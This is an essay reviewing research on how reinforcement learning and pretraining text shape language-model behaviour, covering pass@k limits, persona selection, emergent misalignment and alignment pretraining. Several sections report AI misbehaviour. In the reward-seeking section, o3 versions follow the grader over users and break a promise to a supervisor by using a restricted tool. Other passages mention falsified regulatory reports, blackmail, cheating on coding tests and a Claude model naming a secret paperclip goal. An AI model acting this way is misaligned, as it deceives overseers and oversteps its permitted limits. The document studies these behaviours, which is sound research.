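Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of attempts, while a trained model solves one of them in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 45 per cent of the problems on average and the base model solves 2 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the trained model can solve only one of the two, while the base model has about a 99 per cent chance of solving each problem at least once.

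Yue and colleagues found this crossing in all their tests, which covered mathematics, code and problems with pictures. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent with one attempt, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

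The base model could already solve nearly every problem that the model trained by reward could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what training by reward can achieve. Distillation, in which a model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the share of problems solved above the base model's at every number of attempts. This makes sense, because the stronger model supplies solutions that the student would rarely or never have found.

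It is less clear why training should make some problems harder. A KL penalty ought to protect rare solutions, and most of these experiments left it out. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@128 fell much further. But if that coefficient works like $\beta$ in the formula, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about $e^{1000}$, so such a weak penalty should hardly constrain the model. Loss of variety explains only some of the narrowing, because the trained model still trailed the base model when Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature to make its outputs equally varied.

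### What pass@k can hide

A model can have a high pass@k without solving a problem reliably. With 1,024 attempts, success rates of 1 and 90 per cent both give a score of almost exactly 100, though a user who asks only once is far more likely to get a correct answer at the higher rate. A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36 per cent chance of failing all 1,024. Some of the problems that training seemed to make unsolvable may therefore still be solvable, but less often.

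Guessing is a bigger worry in mathematics. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition that Yue and colleagues used as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 64 per cent chance of finding the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind rare successes by hand to see whether they were lucky guesses. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that it solved in under 5 per cent of attempts, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. So guessing doesn't explain most of the base model's successes, at least on these few problems. Their results on code are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a set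 of tests by luck.

Wen, Liu and colleagues replied with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and found that by this measure reinforcement learning did extend what models could solve. But even correct written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests this by cutting the reasoning short at successive points and checking how much the model's answer changes. It concludes that rewarding only the final answer isn't enough to make the answer depend on the reasoning.

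Yue and colleagues also tried to show that the trained model's solutions already existed in the base model. They measured the base model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token, on solutions to two AIME problems. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of its own. This shows that they resemble text the base model would write, but the test covered only two problems, and an average per token is a poor guide to how likely a whole solution is. At a perplexity of 1.2, a particular 1,000-token solution has a probability of about $10^{-79}$.

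### Longer training and combined skills

The training runs in this study were short by current standards. One of the coding models trained on 12,000 problems for 832 steps. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result, and proposed continual scaling and interaction over several turns as ways to get past the limit.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested longer training in *ProRL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak, which suggests that the earlier result depended partly on testing skills that base models already had.

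*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides cleaner evidence because the skills it tested were invented. A model first learned a set of functions with meaningless names that transform strings of letters. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for applying one function to the result of another. Afterwards it could combine functions in new pairs and in longer chains than any in its training. Training a model to imitate correct answers to the same problems did not have this effect.

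A calculation may explain why the two sides disagree. Suppose a model gets each link of a chain right 30 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning on short chains raises this to 90 per cent. The table shows the effect on longer chains.

| Links in the chain | Before, one attempt | Before, 1,024 attempts | After, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | almost 100% | 81% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 53% | 53% |
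| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.6% | 35% |

Judged by pass@k, training would seem to have added nothing on two-link problems but a new ability on ten-link problems, although the change to the model is the same. "Making old skills more reliable" and "adding a new ability" can therefore describe the same change. Real problems don't divide into independent links, but long proofs and programs need many steps to go right in a row.

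Steering by reward still depends on the training text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the whole process by pretraining small models on artificial reasoning problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* reports that reinforcement learning gave true gains at 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. To carry a skill into a new kind of setting, the model needed at least a little exposure to that setting in pretraining. The step formula would predict this, because outputs that are too rare are almost never rewarded and outputs that are already common have little left to gain.

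The change to the weights can be very simple. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found, across eight models and seven training algorithms, that the largest rank-one part of the weight changes recovered over 99 per cent of the gains in reasoning. A rank-one change to a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights takes only 8,192 numbers to describe, instead of almost 17 million. This fits better with training that redirects existing mechanisms than with training that builds much from scratch. But a change with a short description can still have large effects, as with the short programs of Vergara-Browne and colleagues.

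### Proofs that no training text contained

The largest counterexamples to copying came in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a formula built from three-part clauses. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for this problem needs time of at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c>0$. An OpenAI system refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a modest factor, is

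$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The fraction multiplying $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any $c$. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The result came with a proof of a slightly weaker bound in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two researchers soon posted simpler proofs. The algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length and can count solutions, but it gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman.

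Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an independent refutation, also formalised in Lean. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, using 14 million output tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

No model could have copied these proofs, because nobody had written a refutation before. They are also hard to explain by the frequencies of the training text. Researchers had mostly assumed the hypothesis in order to derive other results, so an ordinary continuation of a paper on the subject would assume it too. Talkie's decoder, which differed from its prompt by one character, went much less far beyond the text.

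Blind luck can't explain the proofs either. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, 14 million tokens would have allowed Claude only 140 attempts. More likely, the model searched at length, and its earlier work changed what it tried next. Each step then only has to be likely given the steps before it, even though the finished proof would have had a negligible probability at the start.

The model is still tied to its training text in the loosest sense, in that it drew on existing human mathematics. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, on subjects that include tensor rank, random variables and octonions, which are eight-dimensional numbers. The model combined this mathematics in a way that no person had. A human mathematician who proved the same theorem would also have depended on the literature.

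The proofs don't show which training stage was responsible. Pretraining presumably supplied most of the mathematics. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model skills needed for a long search, such as checking steps and abandoning dead ends, or it may have made a capable base model more reliable. The length of the search also matters. Separating these effects would require testing the base model and later checkpoints on the same problem with the same budget of 14 million tokens.

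*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applies this kind of design to easier mathematics. It takes successive checkpoints from one pretraining run and trains three copies of each, one by reinforcement learning, one by imitating correct solutions, and one by imitation followed by reinforcement learning on the same questions. Comparing reinforcement learning with imitation from the same checkpoint isolates the effect of the training objective, which comparisons between finished commercial models cannot do.

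### Models that follow the grader

A proof checker rewards almost exactly what developers want. Most graders are less exact, and the tilting formula uses the grader's score, not the behaviour developers had in mind. If two behaviours always earn the same score, the optimum keeps their probabilities in the original ratio. A model that does good work because users want it and one that does good work because the grader rewards it can therefore look the same throughout training.

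*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets what it believes the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

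The method needed the two parties' preferences to conflict. In earlier trials, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preferences at a time. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership then read that European law favored a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. In tests on a set of short Python tasks where the preferences did conflict, the method correctly identified whom each of three models had been trained to please.

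They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and the law, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

One test of honesty required the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool. The task then turned out to be impossible without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

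| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In log odds, the gap grew from 0.75 to 4.2 nats. However, the late model already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents. Reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little, while reading that the grader rewarded honesty made the model mostly honest. The experiment therefore shows that by late training the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, not that the documents made an honest model dishonest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes the same pattern in a test about falsifying regulatory reports.

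Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party. The fine-tuned models often failed to recall the invented preferences in some of the coding environments. o3 is also an old model now, though the researchers cite signs of similar reasoning about graders in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect, though this was a single course project. Olmo's reinforcement learning was probably much lighter than o3's, which might explain the difference, but nobody has yet tested that explanation.

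### Why a trait spreads

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) offers a general framework for such changes, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common and measures each one.

The simplest case follows from the step formula. Suppose each output's probability changes in proportion to how far its score is above the average. If a share $S$ of outputs have some trait, and those outputs score $\delta$ more on average than the rest, then adding up the changes gives

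$$\Delta S = \eta\,S(1-S)\,\delta.$$

A trait spreads if outputs that have it tend to score higher, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. It spreads slowly while it is rare and fastest when half of the outputs have it. With $\eta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, one step raises the share of outputs with the trait by 0.1 percentage points if that share is 1 per cent, and by 2.5 points if it is 50 per cent.

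The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a run is divided equally among 100 coding environments, a trick that exploits a flaw in one environment's tests can earn reward in only 1 per cent of the training, while the habit of working out what the tests check can earn it in all of it. Developers vary their training to produce general abilities, which is sensible, but reward seeking would be an awkward side effect.

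The training text still affects the outcome through the starting value of $S$. Human writing often describes students who study for the exam and employees who work to the target, so a base model can probably produce something like reward-seeking before it receives any reward. In the simple equation, a trait that starts at 0.01 per cent of outputs takes twice as long to reach half of them as one that starts at 1 per cent. In a real run, the rarer trait might never appear in a batch. Geodesic therefore studies models just before heavy reinforcement learning, when pretraining, midtraining and early fine-tuning have already determined which behaviours the reward can act on.

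## Whether the assistant is a character drawn from the text

Much of the text a base model learns to write is about what people say and do, so rewarding a behaviour may also make the model write more like the kind of person who behaves that way. Marks and colleagues develop this idea into a general account, the persona selection model. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a chatbot's user is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing.

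### From predicting people to playing one

Predicting a story well requires keeping track of the people in it. In an example that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this scene, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. A chat is a dialogue between a user and an Assistant, in which the model writes the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues distinguish the network from the character it writes, because a novelist can write a convincing liar without being a liar.

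They credit the idea to Andreas (2022) and the pseudonymous writer janus, among others. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), janus distinguished the simulator from the characters it simulates, much as one might distinguish the laws of physics from the objects that obey them. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot's behaviour is better understood as role-play than in terms of human mental states, according to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). In *the void* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out a difficulty: when developers first asked models to play a helpful AI assistant, the training text contained no such character, so much of its personality was left open. Later models could learn about it from text about earlier chatbots.

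The persona selection model ties an assistant's behavior closely to its training text. According to this model, a chatbot's behavior depends largely on the traits of the Assistant, and those traits draw on characters the language model learned in pretraining. But a character made from familiar traits can still use new facts or solve a problem that nobody has solved.

### What a training example implies

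The account gives a rule for predicting the effects of fine-tuning. Training on a prompt and answer should make the Assistant resemble the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt, and in other ways too.

In the strictest version, fine-tuning works like the Bayesian account of prompting, with characters in place of text sources and training examples in place of sentences. Suppose the model starts with a weight of 90 per cent on a conscientious Assistant, 9.9 per cent on a careless one and 0.1 per cent on a malicious one. When nobody has asked for a security flaw, these characters put one into a program 1, 30 and 60 per cent of the time respectively. After ten examples of such flawed code, the weight on the malicious character is 91 per cent. If malicious characters give hostile advice 30 per cent of the time and the others never do, the rate of hostile advice rises from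 0.03 to 27 per cent, although none of the examples contains any advice. If the user had asked for flawed code and all three characters were equally willing to write it, the weights wouldn't change.

Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong, but the looser rule explains some odd results. One model that learned to use archaic bird names also began to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German. It had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so, so it can't have been imitating example answers, but it may have been recalling a fact about Pangolin.

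### Emergent misalignment

The best-known test of the rule began as an accident. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned assistants on 6,000 examples in which the assistant completes a user's program with code that contains a security flaw. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and that secure code didn't produce it.

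When Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code with prompts that presented it as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The prompt changes what the code implies about its author. Developers can use this effect by rewriting training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour, a method called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully.

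Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did not reproduce this contrast. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and models trained on the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7 per cent more strongly than the first step on the educational version, but the trained models' answers did not show this difference. Changing the prompts may therefore be a less reliable remedy than the original result suggests. Misaligned behaviour can also return when a later prompt resembles the training data, as *Conditional misalignment* found after a different remedy.

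*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a rival explanation, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on the secure and insecure code and had GPT-4o score the models' answers to the eight questions for alignment, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
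|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning alone did not damage the two GPT models. In Qwen3, secure code produced about a third of the decline that insecure code did, so fine-tuning alone probably eroded some of its safety training. Insecure code might erode safety training more than secure code does, but anyone who believes this still has to explain why, and why it should matter whether the user asked for the flaw.

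Another objection is that the persona account could also have explained a different result. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if the models had become sloppy without becoming hostile, supporters could have said that the training had selected a careless programmer. The arithmetic above partly answers this objection. With enough examples, the rarity of malicious programmers matters little, and the result depends on whether they are more likely than careless ones to write this particular code. But nobody measured that before the experiment, so emergent misalignment supports the rule less strongly than a successful advance prediction would.

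### Where the hostility appears

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that researchers can predict emergent misalignment without mentioning characters. They took 822 prompts from real users that a model could answer harmfully, and measured how far the original model's activations on each prompt were from its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Examples written as code also produced about half as much misalignment as examples with the same content written as advice.

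Li and colleagues then instructed models to act evil, and found that distance hardly predicted how harmful their answers were (an average correlation of −0.08). They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona. However, the correlation varied widely between models. In Olmo, it was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, while in Gemma it was +0.69 with the instruction.

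Distance predicts where the change will appear, but it doesn't explain why training on flawed code should lead to hostile remarks. The persona account does, but in its simplest form it doesn't explain why distance should matter. If the model had simply learned that the Assistant is malicious, it should show malice at every opportunity. A reasonable way to combine the two accounts is to suppose that fine-tuning selects a character mainly in contexts that resemble the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that even the pretrained model's activations on a question could predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be, which fits either account.

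The misaligned character also varies with the dataset used to produce it. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96 per cent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one, yet for 65, 97 and 92 per cent of the test questions respectively, they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. The persona account is compatible with both results, since a deceitful character would also deny being misaligned, but it didn't predict which datasets would produce which.

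### Playing a part and changing character

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether taking on a character changes what a model represents as true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each of 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin. They then used probes to score statements on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Scores for false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, rose by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version of the model, scores for false claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them rose by 0.28.

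The models' behaviour differed in the same direction. When challenged on a false claim they had apparently made, the historical characters defended it 14 per cent of the time and the misaligned model 56 per cent. A more thorough method of character training raised the historical characters' rate to 62 per cent, although their probe scores still rose by only 0.12. The two kinds of model faced different false claims, so the sizes of the effects aren't strictly comparable. But the misaligned model still changed more when the researchers matched the amount of training.

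One explanation, consistent with the persona account, is that the model playing Darwin still simulates the usual Assistant acting a part, while emergent misalignment changes the Assistant itself. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest instead that the harmful training partly reshapes the model's view of the world, which would be more than selecting a character.

Costa and Vicente also think that selection is only part of the explanation. They asked their models to answer a questionnaire about morality as 100 different people. GPT-4o's share of answers at the extremes of the scale rose from 19 per cent to 73 per cent after training on insecure code, and to 48 per cent after training on secure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent, though training on secure code produced much of the same change. General knowledge did not detectably decline. Costa and Vicente conclude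 that harmful fine-tuning makes the Assistant darker and also damages the model's ability to portray distinct characters.

### Human habits and shared features

Chatbots sometimes describe themselves as human without any obvious incentive from their training. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues also began a Claude Opus 4 response with a thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. Paperclip-making is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and it is hard to see how post-training could have taught the model this goal.

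These examples are good evidence that the training text affects the Assistant's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the Assistant is a character drawn from that text. People write "our ancestors" in almost every popular article about diet, so a model that only followed phrase frequencies would write it too. Paperclips are also a likely continuation once the prompt has mentioned an AI's secret goal. The bird names are stronger evidence, because phrase frequencies alone don't obviously explain why the model would change its answer about the number of states.

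Research on activations gives more direct support. Templeton and colleagues (2024), cited by Marks and colleagues, found features for sarcasm, secrecy and sycophancy that are active when people in the training text show these traits. Strengthening the features made the Assistant show those traits too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that most strongly controls the effect of the harmful fine-tuning. This feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. Base models have the same direction, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

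A sceptic could reply that any efficient network would use one feature for sarcasm, whoever is being sarcastic. Shared features therefore show that the Assistant is built from the same components as the characters in the text, but not that it is one of them. Marks and colleagues add that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate the share of features that are reused.

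Nadaf tested whether such features cause emergent misalignment. Nadaf gave the Qwen model the same answers twice, first describing the speaker as reckless and then as careful. The differences in the model's activations pointed in similar directions for medicine, code and two other subjects. Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run on harmful data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that the model already represented something the fine-tuning used. However, Nadaf tested only one model, which had already been through post-training, so the directions may not have formed during pretraining.

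### Whether anything stands behind the character

Even if the Assistant is a character, that character might not explain everything a chatbot does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the network has alien aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. Marks and colleagues are unsure where current models fall.

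The "router" is an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism chooses which character to play. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. The user gets a false impression in both cases, but no character is lying in the second, so a test that looks for a lying character could easily miss it.

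Some evidence suggests that post-training also affects what a model writes outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the user would ask the model to solve a problem about dice, and if tails, to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many such prompts, its base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probabilities. The difference may arise because the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences, or because the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters.

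When the chat format is missing, models usually show little sign of hidden aims. Claude Opus 4.6 continued the bare sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" as if it were part of a data file. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are producing text themselves. Post-training has therefore added something like self-recognition, though the paper finds that it centres on the Assistant.

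Some failures don't look like the behaviour of any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then apologised. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a consistent character and failed, as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. That may be true, but if every uncharacteristic answer counts as a failed portrayal, very little could refute the account. Its proponents need to specify in advance which failures would count against it.

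Heavy reinforcement learning is the most serious future challenge to the view that the assistant is a character drawn from the text. Networks that started from random weights learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require characters from text. Marks and colleagues expect training to adapt existing characters when it can, because this is easier than building something new. Their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that their account predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They accept that much more training could weaken the account.

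Reinforcement learning could also distort the character gradually. An Assistant that starts out honest might first make exceptions to honesty for convenient phrasing, then for anything that helps to finish a task, until it resembles no one in the training text. Li and colleagues cite work in which models that learned to cheat for reward became broadly misaligned, which suggests that at least some reinforcement learning changes the character as the rule predicts. The grader's growing influence on o3 is harder to classify, because it could reflect a character who works to meet the target or a drive that belongs to no character.

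### Traits that arrive together

If the rule is right, a trait should be easy to train into a model when many people in the training text have it, and hard to separate from the other traits those people share. Suppose developers train a model to keep its instructions secret by saying "I don't know" when someone asks about them. That answer is a lie, so Marks and colleagues predict that the Assistant will become more willing to lie elsewhere. Training it to say that it can't reveal the instructions keeps them secret without this side effect.

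Nadaf's experiment illustrates how hard it can be to separate broad misalignment from the narrow behaviour that a model is trained on. Removing the shared directions prevented broad misalignment, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and the measure of this behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero. Part of the fall is due to the measure itself, which used the same alignment ratings as the main result. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that it is easier to make a model misaligned in general than on one task alone, as one would expect if the training text contains many malicious people but very few who are malicious only when they write code.

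But traits that usually occur together in people can separate in a model. Weckauff and colleagues found that harmful behaviour and self-description corresponded to nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, which may explain how some models could give harmful answers and still describe themselves as aligned. Educational prompts are an easier way to separate traits, at least in the models where they work. On this evidence, a character's traits are strongly correlated but can be separated, and developers should test for side effects well outside the behaviour they trained.

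Some developers already design their training around the Assistant's character. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the model's AI assistant identity as something that should never change. The company fine-tuned Beam on examples of this identity, then used reinforcement learning with ordinary questions about what the model is and hostile attempts to make it adopt another identity. The report cites evidence that departures from the assistant persona predict misaligned behaviour. This strategy makes sense if the model behaves well mostly because of the character, but it would do little against a router with aims that no character has.

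The hardest traits to instil should be those that hardly any character in the training text has. Developers may want an assistant to be comfortable with being switched off, having no lasting memory or working alongside many copies of itself. People have little experience of any of these, and fictional machines often react badly to being switched off. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend also training models on stories in which AIs handle such situations well.

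## Changing the training text itself

Training on stories about well-behaved AIs changes what a model learns before anyone tries to steer it. If early learning limits later steering, this should work better than correcting a finished model. Musk's plan to rewrite the training text assumed it would. Pretraining a large model is very expensive, so researchers have mostly tested the idea on small models or by adding text late in training.

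### Documents about good and bad AIs

Much of the writing about AI on the web describes AI going wrong. A model trained on it might learn to predict that AI assistants misbehave, and then misbehave when acting as one. This effect is known as self-fulfilling misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on 50 billion tokens.

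The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they removed most writing about AI, using a list of terms, such as "HAL 9000" and "large language models", that matched about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. They trained two more models on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, in which AIs face high-stakes choices. The AIs behave well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

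Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 invented situations with two possible actions in each. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these situations. The other 1,503 had no matching documents and tested whether the effect carried over to them. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action, in per cent.

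| Training text | Situations with matching documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. This makes sense if a model trained without any writing about AI has no basis for predicting what an AI would do. The filtered model scored worse than the ordinary one on questionnaires about traits such as narcissism, but Tice and colleagues think its answers had merely moved closer to chance.

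However, the good documents were very close to the test, and there were about 5.5 billion tokens of them, or roughly two million for each situation they covered. The results on new situations are reassuring, but those questions had the same format, and the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both sets of questions. When the researchers instead used fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, misalignment fell much less. The good documents also hardly changed the models' scores on broad personality traits such as openness. A 6.9-billion-weight model may be too small to generalise from a kind companion in a novel to an AI that refuses to seize power.

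### What survived later training

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, but they still differed afterwards. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one pretrained on ordinary text.

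The model pretrained on bad documents started out worse than the ordinary model but ended up better after post-training, which is harder to explain. If post-training only weakened what pretraining had taught, the order should have stayed the same. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, and that this would make the behaviour easier to target in post-training.

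An early draft of the paper reported that harmless fine-tuning made the models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour, as the elasticity account predicts. The revised version withdraws that claim. In a direct test on realistic data, the models mostly stayed at the level they had reached in post-training, even after 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Good documents didn't make the models robust to harmful data, though. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four broadly misaligned.

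The timing of the documents mattered little. Adding 500 million tokens of them near the end of base training changed the base models at least as much as spreading about ten times as many throughout. After post-training, the rate of misaligned choices was 13.2 per cent with documents throughout base training and 15.2 per cent with documents only in the last 1 per cent. This suggests that the model did not need to learn the documents early for them to work.

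### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested these documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about aligned AIs, and a second trained on the same number about misaligned AIs. A third skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

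On the two-option questions from the original study, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all three did much better than the 6.9-billion-weight models. The copies trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. On the other two, the copy with good documents was less willing to blackmail someone, while the copy with bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both copies did as well as or better than the copy with no extra documents. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating.

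| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | About the size of o4-mini |
| When the documents came | Throughout base training, or only near the end | After pretraining |
| Amount | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million near the end | 340 million tokens |
| Other text mixed in | Yes | No |
| Later training | Conversations and preferences, with safety examples | Reasoning, with no safety examples |
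| Reasoning before the answer | No | Yes |
| Tests of conduct | Two-option questions | Two-option questions, chats and agent tasks |

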